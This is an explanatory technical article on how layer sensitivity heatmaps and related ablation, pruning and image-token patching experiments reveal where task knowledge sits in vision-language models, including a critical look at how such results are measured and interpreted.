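# Layer sensitivity heatmaps in vision-language models: what they show about where task knowledge is located

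## What a vision-language model consists of, and why it still runs with a layer switched off

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually combines a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), with a language model, which produces the answer. The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design but different learned weights. Every question passes through all the layers in order. A layer sensitivity heatmap is a grid showing how the model's accuracy on each of many tasks changes when researchers disable or alter those layers one at a time.

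LLaVA-Next, a VLM with publicly downloadable weights, has 32 such layers in the version built on Meta's Llama 3. Suppose a researcher gives it a geography quiz and a test of counting objects in photographs, then switches off the twelfth layer and repeats both tests. If the geography score drops and the counting score does not change, one possible explanation is that the model stores its geography knowledge in layer twelve. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, ran this kind of experiment layer by layer on close to a hundred tasks. How to interpret the results depends on how the layers fit together and on what the tests measure.

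### From image to answer

The vision encoder divides the image into patches of a fixed size and outputs one vector for each. In the LLaVA models the encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The language model needs vectors of a different length, so a small network, the projector, converts them. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, write the whole input stage in four lines:

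Z_v = φ(I)

Z̃_v = ψ(Z_v)

Z_t = Emb(P)

H⁰ = [Z̃_v ; Z_t]

Here φ is the encoder, I the image and ψ the projector. Emb is a lookup table that assigns a vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt P. The last line joins the two lists end to end. The language model then handles the projected patches, or image tokens, much as it handles words. Each token, image or text, occupies one position in a single sequence, and the model's layers, called decoder layers, update the vector at every position.

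To produce a word, the model takes the final layer's vector at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. It outputs the word with the highest score. In the geography quiz, any information from the picture that the answer depends on must therefore reach the last position by the end of the final layer.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how information from the image reaches the last position, where the model predicts its answer, in four LLaVA models. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13b, they stopped the question's positions from drawing on the image's positions in nine neighbouring layers at a time, moved this window up the stack, and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the window was around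 the first few layers. A second, smaller fall of about 21% occurred around the tenth layer on four of the six question types. Cutting the last position off from the image directly made little difference on most question types, but cutting it off from the question in the middle layers lowered the probability by up to about 30%. The image therefore shapes the question's vectors first, and they then shape the vector at the last position. Because each test blocked nine layers together, the experiment shows the order of these steps across the stack but gives little evidence of how much any single layer contributes.

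### A layer as two additions

Each decoder layer contains an attention module and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call a feed-forward network). Write h for the vector at one position as it enters the layer. If we leave out the normalisation steps, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. Attn(h) is shorthand, because the attention output at one position also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. The module computes a weight for the position itself and for each one before it, and adds up transformed versions of their vectors in those proportions. Attention is the only module that moves information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Attention might bring the outline of a coast from the image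 tokens to the word "country" in the question, and an MLP might then turn the vector at that word into one that favours "Portugal".

Neither module overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Over L layers the final vector is therefore a sum,

h_final = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where a and m are the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. In a 32-layer model that makes 64 contributions on top of the original input.

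Setting the attention weights of layer twelve to zero makes Attn(h) zero, so the first equation becomes h′ = h and the layer's output becomes h″ = h + MLP(h). This output has the right length and still contains everything the first eleven layers added, so layer thirteen can process it. If each module's output replaced its input instead of being added to it, zeroing one module would pass on a vector of zeros and erase the information from both the image and the question.

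Liu and colleagues mainly use this intervention, so "switching off a layer" in their maps means switching off half of it and leaving the MLP in place. They keep the MLP because zeroing it does too much damage, but they describe that damage inconsistently. In the main text, they report a catastrophic loss from zeroing the MLP of even a single layer. The appendix presents the fuller experiment and is probably the better guide. There, they report a collapse only when the MLP is zeroed in the early layers or the final one. In most middle layers, zeroing it causes no collapse, but also no notable gain in accuracy.

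A network with a layer switched off still runs, but it may give wrong answers. The terms of the sum are not independent, because every later layer takes as input a stream that now lacks the missing layer's contribution. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain that this does little harm if the contribution is small compared with the stream it joins, since the later layers then receive nearly the same input and their outputs hardly change. Deleting an early layer should do more damage than deleting a late one, because more layers then have to work with altered input.

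They tested this on text-only language models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each block of consecutive layers, removed the block with the smallest angle, and then trained the model a little further to repair the join. On MMLU, a four-option test of general and academic knowledge, accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 45 to 55% of the layers of the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. It then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. However, Llama-2-70B lost accuracy on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense completion) with any amount of pruning.

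VLMs seem to lose more performance than text-only models when layers are removed. In *Short-LVLM*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2025) removed the same randomly chosen layers from VLMs and from the text-only models those VLMs are built on, and did nothing to compensate for the missing layers. They repeated this for ten random selections. With a fifth of the layers removed, Qwen-VL-Chat kept 65.8% of its original performance, while the text-only Qwen kept 85.1%. However, they scored the two models on different benchmarks, which may account for part of the gap.

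The damage also depends heavily on the task. Khaki and colleagues removed a quarter of the removable decoder layers from Qwen3-VL-4B, choosing those that changed the vectors least on mathematical prompts, and then trained the model briefly to stabilise it. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.0% on school science questions, but from 73.5% to 25.7% on NuminaMath, a set of competition problems. The extra training may account for some of the NuminaMath drop, since it lowered scores on chart questions even in a model with all its layers. But after the same training with only a tenth of the layers removed, the model still scored 52.4% on NuminaMath, so the deletions caused much of the drop.

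Which layers can be removed also depends on which ability must be preserved. According to *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), a search designed to preserve a text model's prediction of ordinary text removes a continuous run of middle-to-late layers, while one designed to preserve the model's preference for correct task answers removes layers scattered through the stack.

### What the tests measure

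The tests come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks divide their questions into named sub-tasks, and these form the rows of a heatmap. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, which is built from school curricula. *MMBench* (2023) covers a broad range of perception and reasoning, and *MathVista* (2023) covers mathematics with figures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a selection of questions from six earlier benchmarks.

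| Benchmark | Named divisions | Guessing level |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 6 disciplines, 30 subjects, 183 subfields | 22.1% (validation set) |
| ScienceQA | 3 subjects, 26 topics, 127 categories, 379 skills | 39.8% |
| MMBench | 20 ability dimensions | about 0% under its strict scoring |
| MMStar | 6 capabilities, 18 finer axes | 24.6% |
| MathVista | 5 task types, 7 types of reasoning | 17.9% |

MMStar contains both tests from the opening example. Object counting is one axis of its "fine-grained perception" capability, and geography and earth science form one axis of "science and technology". Each capability has 250 questions, and each axis has roughly a third of those. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions, 30 for each subject, so a single answer changes a subject's score by 3.3 percentage points. Categories can also overlap. MathVista sorts the same questions by task and by type of reasoning,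 so a problem about a triangle can count towards both "geometry problem solving" and "geometry reasoning", and two rows of a heatmap may be based partly on the same questions.

Most of the questions are multiple choice. Accuracy is the percentage that the model answers correctly, and the guessing level is the accuracy expected from random choice, which is 25% if every question has four options. A model that scores 30% on such a test has shown very little knowledge that an intervention could remove.

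The score from random guessing varies more than the four-option case suggests. Lu and colleagues measured it on ScienceQA by choosing at random among each question's actual options, and got 46.1% on the social science questions and 29.3% on the language ones. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* lists 24.2% for ScienceQA, roughly what four options per question would give, but the measured figures are safer to use. Random guessing scores low on MathVista because some questions have no options to choose from, so a guesser gets no credit on them. MMBench repeats each question with the options in rotated order and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a random guesser would get credit for one question in 256.

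Always giving the most frequent answer scores 26.8% on MMMU's validation set, while random choice scores 22.1%. A damaged model that has fallen into repeating one letter can therefore score a few points above random choice without understanding anything.

Many questions also do not require the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports that, for 57.2% of ScienceQA questions, at least six of eight text-only language models answered correctly without the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.7% on ScienceQA with the images and 64.1% without them. If switching off a layer lowers a model's ScienceQA score, the model may have become worse at recalling facts from text, and its handling of images may be unaffected. MMStar is better suited to testing vision, because its makers discarded the items that more than two of the eight text-only models could answer, then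 checked the rest by hand.

### Necessary, sufficient and exclusive

Suppose that the geography score does fall when layer twelve goes. Three different claims about the layer are then easy to run together.

A component is *necessary* for a task if removing only that component makes the model fail at the task or do clearly worse. It is *sufficient* if adding it to a model that can't do the task makes the model able to do it. It is *exclusive* to a task if the model's performance on other tasks does not depend on it.

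Gromov and colleagues argue that if removing a layer leaves question-answering accuracy unchanged, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge the questions require. The inference is sound, but it does not rule out that the layer holds a copy of that knowledge. If two layers each held a copy and the model could use either, neither layer would be necessary on its own.

A component can also be necessary for a task without being exclusive to it, and this is common. Liu and colleagues report in their appendix that zeroing one of the early MLPs ruins every task, including geography and counting. These MLPs are necessary for geography in the same sense as the vision encoder, and nobody would say the model's geographic knowledge is located in the vision encoder. To make layer twelve a candidate for that location, a researcher would at least have to show that counting and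 many other tasks survive its removal.

Each cell of a heatmap holds a sensitivity score, which is the change in one task's accuracy when one layer is switched off. The score is evidence of necessity, or whether the task needs that layer. Comparing the same layer's scores across many tasks gives evidence of exclusivity, or whether other tasks need it too, but only for the tasks tested. Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment because a layer cannot answer a question by itself. The researcher has to put the layer, or what it computes, into a model that fails at geography and see whether that model's geography score goes up.

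## How a layer sensitivity heatmap is computed

Liu and colleagues made heatmaps for three VLMs: LLaVA-Next-LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL2-40B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The rows come from the five benchmarks already described and a sixth, SEED-Bench, which has 19,000 multiple-choice questions covering 12 abilities.

The procedure is simple but takes a lot of computing. The researchers run the unmodified model on every question and record its accuracy on each task. They then set the attention weights of the first decoder layer to zero, leave everything else alone, including the vision encoder, and run all the questions again. Next they restore the first layer and zero the second, and they continue in this way to the end of the stack. For task T and layer i, the sensitivity score is

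v_i(T) = Acc(M_i, T) − Acc(M_base, T),

where M_base is the unmodified model and M_i is the model with layer i altered. A negative score means that accuracy fell. A 32-layer model has to go through each benchmark 33 times, so MMMU's 900 validation questions alone require 29,700 answers.

This invented example has three tasks and a four-layer model. Each cell shows the accuracy in per cent, followed by the sensitivity score in percentage points.

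| Task | Unmodified | Layer 1 off | Layer 2 off | Layer 3 off | Layer 4 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 60 | 30 (−30) | 58 (−2) | 45 (−15) | 61 (+1) |
| Counting | 50 | 28 (−22) | 54 (+4) | 49 (−1) | 50 (0) |
| Chart reading | 40 | 26 (−14) | 43 (+3) | 40 (0) | 37 (−3) |

The heatmap leaves out the accuracies and shows each score as a colour. Liu and colleagues use red for gains and blue for losses. Some other groups use red for losses, so readers need to check the legend before comparing two maps. The four scores in the geography row, (−30, −2, −15, +1), form that task's task-layer interaction vector.

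In this example, accuracy on every task depends on layer 1, so that layer reveals little about geography in particular. Layer 3 is a better candidate for something specific to geography, because counting and chart reading hardly change without it. Results like the small positive scores for layer 2 lead researchers to report interference layers. However, all four scores in a row share one base accuracy. If the unmodified model happened to do two points worse than usual on the counting questions, every score in the counting row would be two points too high, and the whole row would look redder.

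### What zeroing attention removes

The attention module has four weight matrices. Let x_j be the normalised vector at position j. Two of the matrices, W_Q and W_K, set the weight a_ij that position i gives to position j. The other two, W_V and W_O, transform the vectors it collects:

Attn_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j.

Real models do this in several parallel "heads", but the same argument applies to each. If all four matrices are zero, the weights a_ij are equal, since nothing distinguishes one position from another. The module then averages vectors of zeros, so its output is zero.

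The MLP still runs, but on h instead of h + Attn(h), so the layer's output changes by

−Attn(h) + [MLP(h) − MLP(h + Attn(h))].

The first term is the contribution that attention would have made, and the bracket is the MLP's response to an input it never received in training. Each heatmap cell records their combined effect, so accuracy might fall because of the MLP's response even when the task did not need the attention output itself.

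Zeroing stops a layer from moving information between positions. In the geography quiz, the word "country" could no longer receive information from the image tokens at the zeroed layer, though it still could at the other 31. The zeroed layer still uses all of its MLP weights, which are about four-fifths of each layer's weights in LLaVA-Next's language model, so Liu and colleagues' claim that zeroing nullifies the layer's learned knowledge is too strong.

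Skipping the whole layer is a larger intervention. The output is then h, a change of −Attn(h) − MLP(h + Attn(h)). In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed entire layers from text-only language models, choosing them separately for each of nine tasks by their effect on accuracy. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that on some kinds of problem, language models tolerate having layers skipped, reordered or run in parallel. These results do not carry over directly to an attention-only map. If a model can do without a layer's attention module but not its MLP, the layer would look unimportant in an attention-only map and essential in a whole-layer map.

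### Other ways of altering the weights

Liu and colleagues also tried setting every attention weight to 1/N, where N is the matrix's first dimension. They call this uniform scaling, although it replaces the learned weights rather than rescaling them. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix sets every output coordinate to the sum of the vector's coordinates divided by N. With N = 4, the vector (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and a second such matrix leaves it unchanged.

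The same thing happens at every position. W_V turns each x_j into a single number s_j repeated in all coordinates, the attention weights average these numbers over positions, and W_O returns another constant vector. The result is

Attn_i = c_i · (1, 1, …, 1),

where c_i is one number for each position. If we stack these outputs as rows, every row is a multiple of the same vector, which is what Liu and colleagues mean when they call the output a rank-one matrix. The module can still pass one number between positions, but it has lost everything it learned about where to look and what to bring back.

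Algebraically, this intervention seems closely related to zeroing. When the positive and negative coordinates of x_j nearly cancel, as they often do in long vectors, s_j is small and so is c_i. The residual stream then passes the attention module almost unchanged, as it does under zeroing. Some agreement between the two interventions would therefore be unsurprising and would be little evidence of how an unrelated intervention would behave. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the two as fundamentally different and treat agreement between them as a strong check.

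A third option replaces the weights with their mean. If that is one average per matrix, each matrix's entries are again equal, so the output is again constant across coordinates and only the size of the constant changes. The mean of a trained weight matrix is usually close to zero, so this intervention should also resemble zeroing.

Replacing a layer's weights with random noise has a very different effect from zeroing them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem in which the model must use similar triangles to find the length of a side. With a layer zeroed, the model answers in fluent English and chooses an option, though it applies Pythagoras's theorem instead of similar triangles. With noise, it produces fragments of words in several scripts mixed with pieces of computer code. Zeroing removes a contribution from the residual stream, while noise adds a new one in an arbitrary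 direction, which every later layer then processes. A map made with noise would mostly show how well the model withstands corrupted input, so Liu and colleagues left noise out of their comparisons.

### Zeroing the MLP instead

Liu and colleagues' heatmaps cover only attention, but their appendix includes an experiment on MLPs, which uses LLaVA-Next and MMStar's six capabilities. The largest loss on each capability is at an early layer, and it is 47.6 points on coarse perception (judging an image as a whole), 46.4 on instance reasoning (about particular objects and their relations), 38.0 on logical reasoning, 36.8 on fine-grained perception, 25.6 on mathematics, and 22.0 on science and technology. Losses at the final layer apparently range from 10.8 to 28.4 points across tasks, and the marked losses in the middle layers are mostly 5 to 8 points.

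The early losses are too large to be explained by lost knowledge alone. LLaVA-Next scores roughly 30% on the science and technology questions, so a fall of 22 points leaves it at about 8%, while random guessing on MMStar scores 24.6%. A model that had lost all its science knowledge but still chose an option would score near the guessing level, so many of the damaged model's outputs probably contained no usable answer. This agrees with the main text's remark that zeroing MLPs often makes the output incoherent.

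It also explains why coarse perception seems to suffer most. The six losses fall in nearly the same order as the tasks' original accuracies, which range from about 65% for coarse perception to about 30% for mathematics and for science and technology. When the model stops answering altogether, a task that starts at 65% loses more accuracy. The model probably failed completely on both perception and science, so the scores alone don't show that early MLPs matter twice as much for perception.

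The lack of notable gains in the middle of the stack is a better reason for choosing attention. Liu and colleagues concentrated on attention modules because an intervention that produces few gains is of little use for finding interference layers. This choice limits the scope of their heatmaps, since a pale column means only that the model can do without that layer's attention, and the layer's MLP may still matter.

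### Do zeroing and uniform replacement agree?

To show that their findings do not depend on zeroing, Liu and colleagues drew a scatter plot for each benchmark. Each point is one task and one layer, with accuracy under uniform replacement on the horizontal axis and accuracy under zeroing on the vertical axis. They report a strong and statistically significant correlation on all six benchmarks, and conclude that interference layers reflect an intrinsic property of the model.

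The plots use accuracies where they should use sensitivity scores. A model that gets 64% on coarse perception and 30% on science questions will stay near those figures after almost any mild intervention, so easy tasks appear in the upper right of the plot and hard ones in the lower left, regardless of which layers the two methods affect.

We can work out how much correlation this produces. Each accuracy is the task's base accuracy plus a sensitivity score. Let B be the variance of the base accuracies across tasks, let S be the variance of the scores (the same for both methods), and let ρ be the correlation between the two methods' scores. If the scores are unrelated to the base accuracies, the correlation between the raw accuracies is

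r = (B + ρS) / (B + S),

because both methods share the same base. In the uniform-replacement results for MMStar, the base accuracies range from 30.0% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so B is about 144. Suppose that the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, so S is 16. If the two methods' scores have nothing to do with each other (ρ = 0), r is still 0.90. If every gain under one method is an equally large loss under the other (ρ = −1), r is 0.80.

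Raw accuracies can therefore correlate strongly even when the two methods disagree completely about which layers help and which interfere. Correlating the scores would be a better test. Subtracting each layer's average score first would be better still, since a layer that damages every task under both methods also raises the correlation.

The appendix has some more direct evidence, though it is also imperfect. For each task and intervention, Liu and colleagues picked the layer whose alteration helped most on ten sample questions, then measured the effect of altering it on the remaining questions. The table gives the changes for LLaVA-Next on MMStar and the base accuracy each implies.

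| MMStar capability | Zeroing | Uniform replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | −2.9 (base 66.7) | +2.4 (base 63.8) |
| Fine-grained perception | +0.9 (base 41.0) | −0.4 (base 41.4) |
| Instance reasoning | +3.8 (base 53.8) | −2.8 (base 53.8) |
| Science and technology | +1.0 (base 31.9) | −5.2 (base 30.0) |
| Logical reasoning | −3.8 (base 42.4) | −1.0 (base 41.0) |
| Mathematics | +2.9 (base 28.1) | +3.8 (base 30.5) |

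The signs differ in the first four rows. The fourth is doubtful because another table in the same appendix lists a 3.8-point loss for science and technology under zeroing, and the labels in one of the two tables seem to have been mixed up. The signs also differ on two of five MMBench tasks, attribute recognition (−3.1 against +0.5) and image emotion (+0.6 against −0.6). In total, they conflict on five or six of the eleven tasks.

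This doesn't prove that the interventions have opposite effects on the same layer, because the search picked a layer separately for each method and may have picked different ones. The base accuracies also differ, by 2.9 points on coarse perception. That gap is as large as the effect in question and suggests that the two rows are based on different test questions. Mean replacement should behave much like zeroing, according to the algebra above, yet it lowered accuracy on three of the five capabilities for which the search found a layer, including by 6.2 points on fine-grained perception. Differences in the chosen layer or the sampled questions are a more plausible cause than the tiny difference in the weights.

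Liu and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice of operation. They may be right, but the comparisons vary the layer and the operation together, so they cannot separate the two effects. A more useful comparison would apply both operations to the same layer and test them on the same questions. The full heatmaps must contain those results, and correlating their cells would take little extra work.

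### Accuracy loss and other measures of importance

The MLP results exposed a weakness of plain differences in accuracy, which is that tasks with a high starting score can lose more. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, correct for this by comparing accuracies above the guessing level r:

relevance = 1 − max(Acc_removed − r, 0) / max(Acc_full − r, 0).

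A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model has fallen to guessing or below. Negative values mean improvement, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' sign convention. In layer 1 of the invented example, where the guessing level is 25%, geography drops from 60% to 30% and scores 1 − 5/35 = 0.86. Chart reading drops from 40% to 26% and scores 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. Chart reading scores higher, despite losing about half as many points, because it lost a larger share of its accuracy above guessing.

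The correction leaves the score undefined when the full model does no better than chance, and makes it unstable when the model does only slightly better. LLaVA-Next's science and technology accuracy is only about five points above MMStar's guessing level, so a one-point change in accuracy would shift the relevance by about 0.2.

Many researchers avoid using accuracy because it is slow to measure. Like Gromov and colleagues, they use the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output vectors, and treat a layer as unimportant if it barely changes the vector's direction. One pass through the data gives a value for every layer, whereas measuring accuracy takes a separate pass for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues timed both methods while removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recomputing the scores after each removal. Cosine similarity took about nine minutes on average, and accuracy took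 4.6 hours.

The two measures often disagree. In OLMo, a 32-layer text-only language model, layer 16 barely changes the direction of its input vector, so it looks dispensable by cosine similarity. But removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, and the model fell to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Over the 28 middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. These correlations are negative, as expected, because removing layers that turn the vector more should cause larger losses, but they are weak.

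Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity put layers in the wrong rank 93.8% of the time, counting any deviation from the exact rank among 28, however small, as an error. The rate falls to 53.6% if only substantial errors count.

A small change made by one layer can greatly affect a model's answer if later layers amplify it. Suppose a layer receives the vector (10, 0) and adds 0.1 to the second coordinate. The cosine of the angle between input and output is 0.99995, so the layer appears to do almost nothing. But if a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000, it becomes 100 and can decide the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, it is possible to construct a transformer whose accuracy falls from perfect to zero when the layer with the lowest cosine score is removed, however low that score is. The theorem concerns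 purpose-built networks, but the OLMo result is evidence that something similar, though less extreme, happens in a trained one.

The choice of measure also affects conclusions about tasks. Maps based on cosine similarity look much alike across datasets, which had suggested that the same layers are unimportant for every task. But removing OLMo's layer 14 lowers accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Gromov and colleagues had found that any amount of pruning hurt common-sense completion. When Hinostroza and colleagues used accuracy to choose which layers to remove from LLaMA-3-8B, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on the same test after losing 22% of its layers.

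### How the model gives its answer

Researchers who measure accuracy can score a multiple-choice question in more than one way. They can let the model write an answer and extract the chosen option from the text, as Liu and colleagues do. They can also compute the probability the model assigns to each option, without having it write anything, and count the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

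Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on two text-only models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed one layer at a time and tested each altered model on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. When they scored the options by probability, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When they had the same altered models write their answers to the same benchmark, removing middle and deep layers caused substantial losses too.

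Song and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning and long-range coherence, which are needed to write an answer but not to rank four options. Part of the difference may also arise because a damaged model can still rank the right option first when it can't write a clean answer, and because errors build up over a long output. If each word has a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong, a hundred-word answer has only a 37% chance of containing no such error. Maps based on written answers, such as Liu and colleagues', include these failures.

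Since the scoring method alone can make deep layers look important on MMLU, it may also partly explain why Song and colleagues found that retrieval depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deep ones. They used probabilities to score their retrieval test, in which the model looks up a value stored under a key, but used written answers for their main reasoning test, the school arithmetic set GSM8K. On GSM8K, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including 6, 23 and 35, could lower accuracy by 50 points or more. A fairer comparison is between HellaSwag (common-sense completion) and MathQA (mathematical problems), which they scored in the same way on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Removing an early layer lowered HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a later one hardly changed it. On MathQA the losses reached only 6 points but extended into the middle layers. This supports some real difference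 between the tasks, though a smaller one than the retrieval and GSM8K results suggest.

### Replacing a layer or exchanging two

Instead of disabling a layer, a researcher can test whether another layer could do its work. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compares two ways of doing this. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange exchanges the two, so that both still run but in the opposite order. If g₁ and g₂ are the total additions that two neighbouring layers make to the residual stream, the outputs are

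normal: x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

replacement of the first: x + g₂(x) + g₂(x + g₂(x))

interchange: x + g₂(x) + g₁(x + g₂(x)).

Replacement removes g₁ from the model, while interchange keeps both functions and changes only their inputs. Garcia measures the effect by how much the model's next-word probabilities change (the KL divergence, which is zero if they don't change), and finds that interchange generally changes them less than replacement does. Two layers that interchange easily don't necessarily do the same job, since it may be that neither depends much on the other's output.

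Garcia then used each test to choose layers for deletion and measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Interchange was clearly the better test for choosing layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Deleting layer 17, chosen using interchange, raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting layer 32, chosen using replacement, raised it by 11.2%. When three layers were deleted, the increases were 10.2% with interchange and 48.1% with replacement.

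In Llama-3.1-8B, the tests again selected different layers, 25 and 11, but deleting either one raised perplexity by 9.2%. For five deletions, the interchange test selected layers 22 to 26 and the replacement test selected layers 7 to 11. Perplexity rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, 85.0% in one and 84.7% in the other.

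## Maps made by changing only the image tokens

Zeroing or skipping a layer affects how the model processes both the question and the image. Several research groups instead leave the weights alone and remove or replace only the image tokens, at one or more layers. Their maps show at which layers the model still uses the image. A layer where this change has no effect may still be essential for processing the words.

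A whole-layer map would mark the early layers as vital, even though a map made by changing only the image tokens would mark them as almost unused. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, withheld the image from the first six layers of three VLMs, and average performance on six benchmarks stayed above 90% of normal. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also reports that image tokens can skip the first six layers without harming general performance. But when Palacios and colleagues skipped a few early layers on text-only tasks, performance fell almost to chance.

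### Swapping the image at one layer

A VLM first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token at a time. In the attention formula given earlier, W_K x_j is the key of position j and W_V x_j is its value. In the LLaVA models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the image tokens come before the question, and no position can draw on later ones, so the image's keys and values do not depend on the question or answer. The software computes them once, stores them in a *key-value cache* and reuses them for every new token. Each layer has its own keys and values, so a 28-layer model stores 28 sets for one image.

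Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, replaced one of these sets at a time. Suppose one picture shows the word "method" and another shows "theory". They copy the second picture's keys and values at layer 22 into the first picture's cache and ask the model what the word is. The other 27 sets still come from the picture of "method". If the answer changes, it depended on the image's keys and values at layer 22. The *change rate* is the percentage of image pairs for which the answer changes.

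The two images in each pair differ in only one respect, so a change can be traced to one visual ability. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27.

| Ability | Image pair | What counts as a change | Where the rate peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A photograph of an object and a blank canvas | The model answers that the object is absent | Layers 0–10, with some effect at almost all layers |
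| Counting | Scenes with different numbers of an object | The number changes | About layer 12 (87.4%) |
| Grounding (locating an object) | The same object in two places | The predicted box matches the object's place in the inserted image | Layer 18 (100%) |
| Text reading | Different words on a blank background | The text changes | Layer 22 (92.8%) |

The grounding result is the strongest because a change counts only if the new answer matches the inserted image. In the text-reading test, any change counts, so a garbled word scores the same as "theory". The heights of the peaks therefore can't be compared across abilities, although their positions may be comparable.

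Shi and colleagues conclude that most visual abilities occupy narrow blocks of two or three layers, which they call vision function layers, and that other layers contribute negligibly. The blocks look wider in their own figures. To choose layers for a fine-tuning experiment, they list every layer where the counting change rate is above zero, which gives 12 of the 28 layers (10 to 17 and 20 to 23). They place counting at layers 14 to 16 in their introduction but at about layer 12 in their results. They report no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of two layers is more than noise.

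### Removing the image from a layer onwards

Shi and colleagues could not use swapping on most benchmark questions because those questions have no matching image that differs in only one respect. They instead deleted the image tokens at a single layer, but the effect was often too small to interpret. It makes sense that deletion has a smaller effect than swapping. Swapping puts a competing answer into the cache, whereas deletion at layer 22 only removes the word "method" from that layer, and the model can still read it at other layers.

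A high change rate at a swapping peak means that the image information at that layer can override the image information at all the others. The layer may still not be necessary in the sense defined earlier, and the weak effect of deleting single layers suggests that often it is not.

To get a measurable effect, Shi and colleagues deleted the image tokens from a chosen layer onward. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in per cent. CV-Bench tests spatial understanding, TextVQA asks about text in photographs, and ChartQA asks about charts.

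| Layers without the image | ScienceQA | MMMU | CV-Bench | ChartQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Last 4 | 87.4 | 50.8 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Last 8 | 87.4 | 50.6 | 80.6 | 20.5 | 15.3 |
| Last 12 | 87.2 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
| Last 18 | 77.3 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 14.3 | 12.2 |

Removing the image from layers 20 to 23, in addition to the last four, eliminates most of the model's ability to read text. This range contains the swapping peak at layer 22. The spatial score begins to fall when the image is also removed from layers 16 to 19, which include the grounding peak at layer 18. The agreement is good evidence for the order of the abilities because the two experiments used different images and measures.

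The order also holds in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the critical layers come earlier. The model's TextVQA score falls only from 47.2% to 44.8% without the image in the last eight of its 32 layers, but to 18.1% without it in the last sixteen. The critical layers therefore lie between 50% and 75% of the way through the model, compared with 71% to 86% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A flat column can mean that the model hardly used the image for that task, not that it finished using the image early. ScienceQA scores barely change until the image is missing from 18 layers, but many of the questions can be answered without an image. Shi and colleagues found the same problem within CV-Bench. As they removed the image from more layers, accuracy on counting and depth questions fell towards the guessing level, while accuracy on questions about distance and spatial relations held up much better. They attribute the difference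 to language priors, meaning that the model can guess the likely answer from the wording.

### Sweeping from both ends

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) kept the image tokens in place and replaced what the layers compute for them. This is a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input or with an average. They ran 100 example questions through the model and averaged the output of each attention and MLP matrix over the image positions. At a patched layer, every image token receives these averages instead of its own results.

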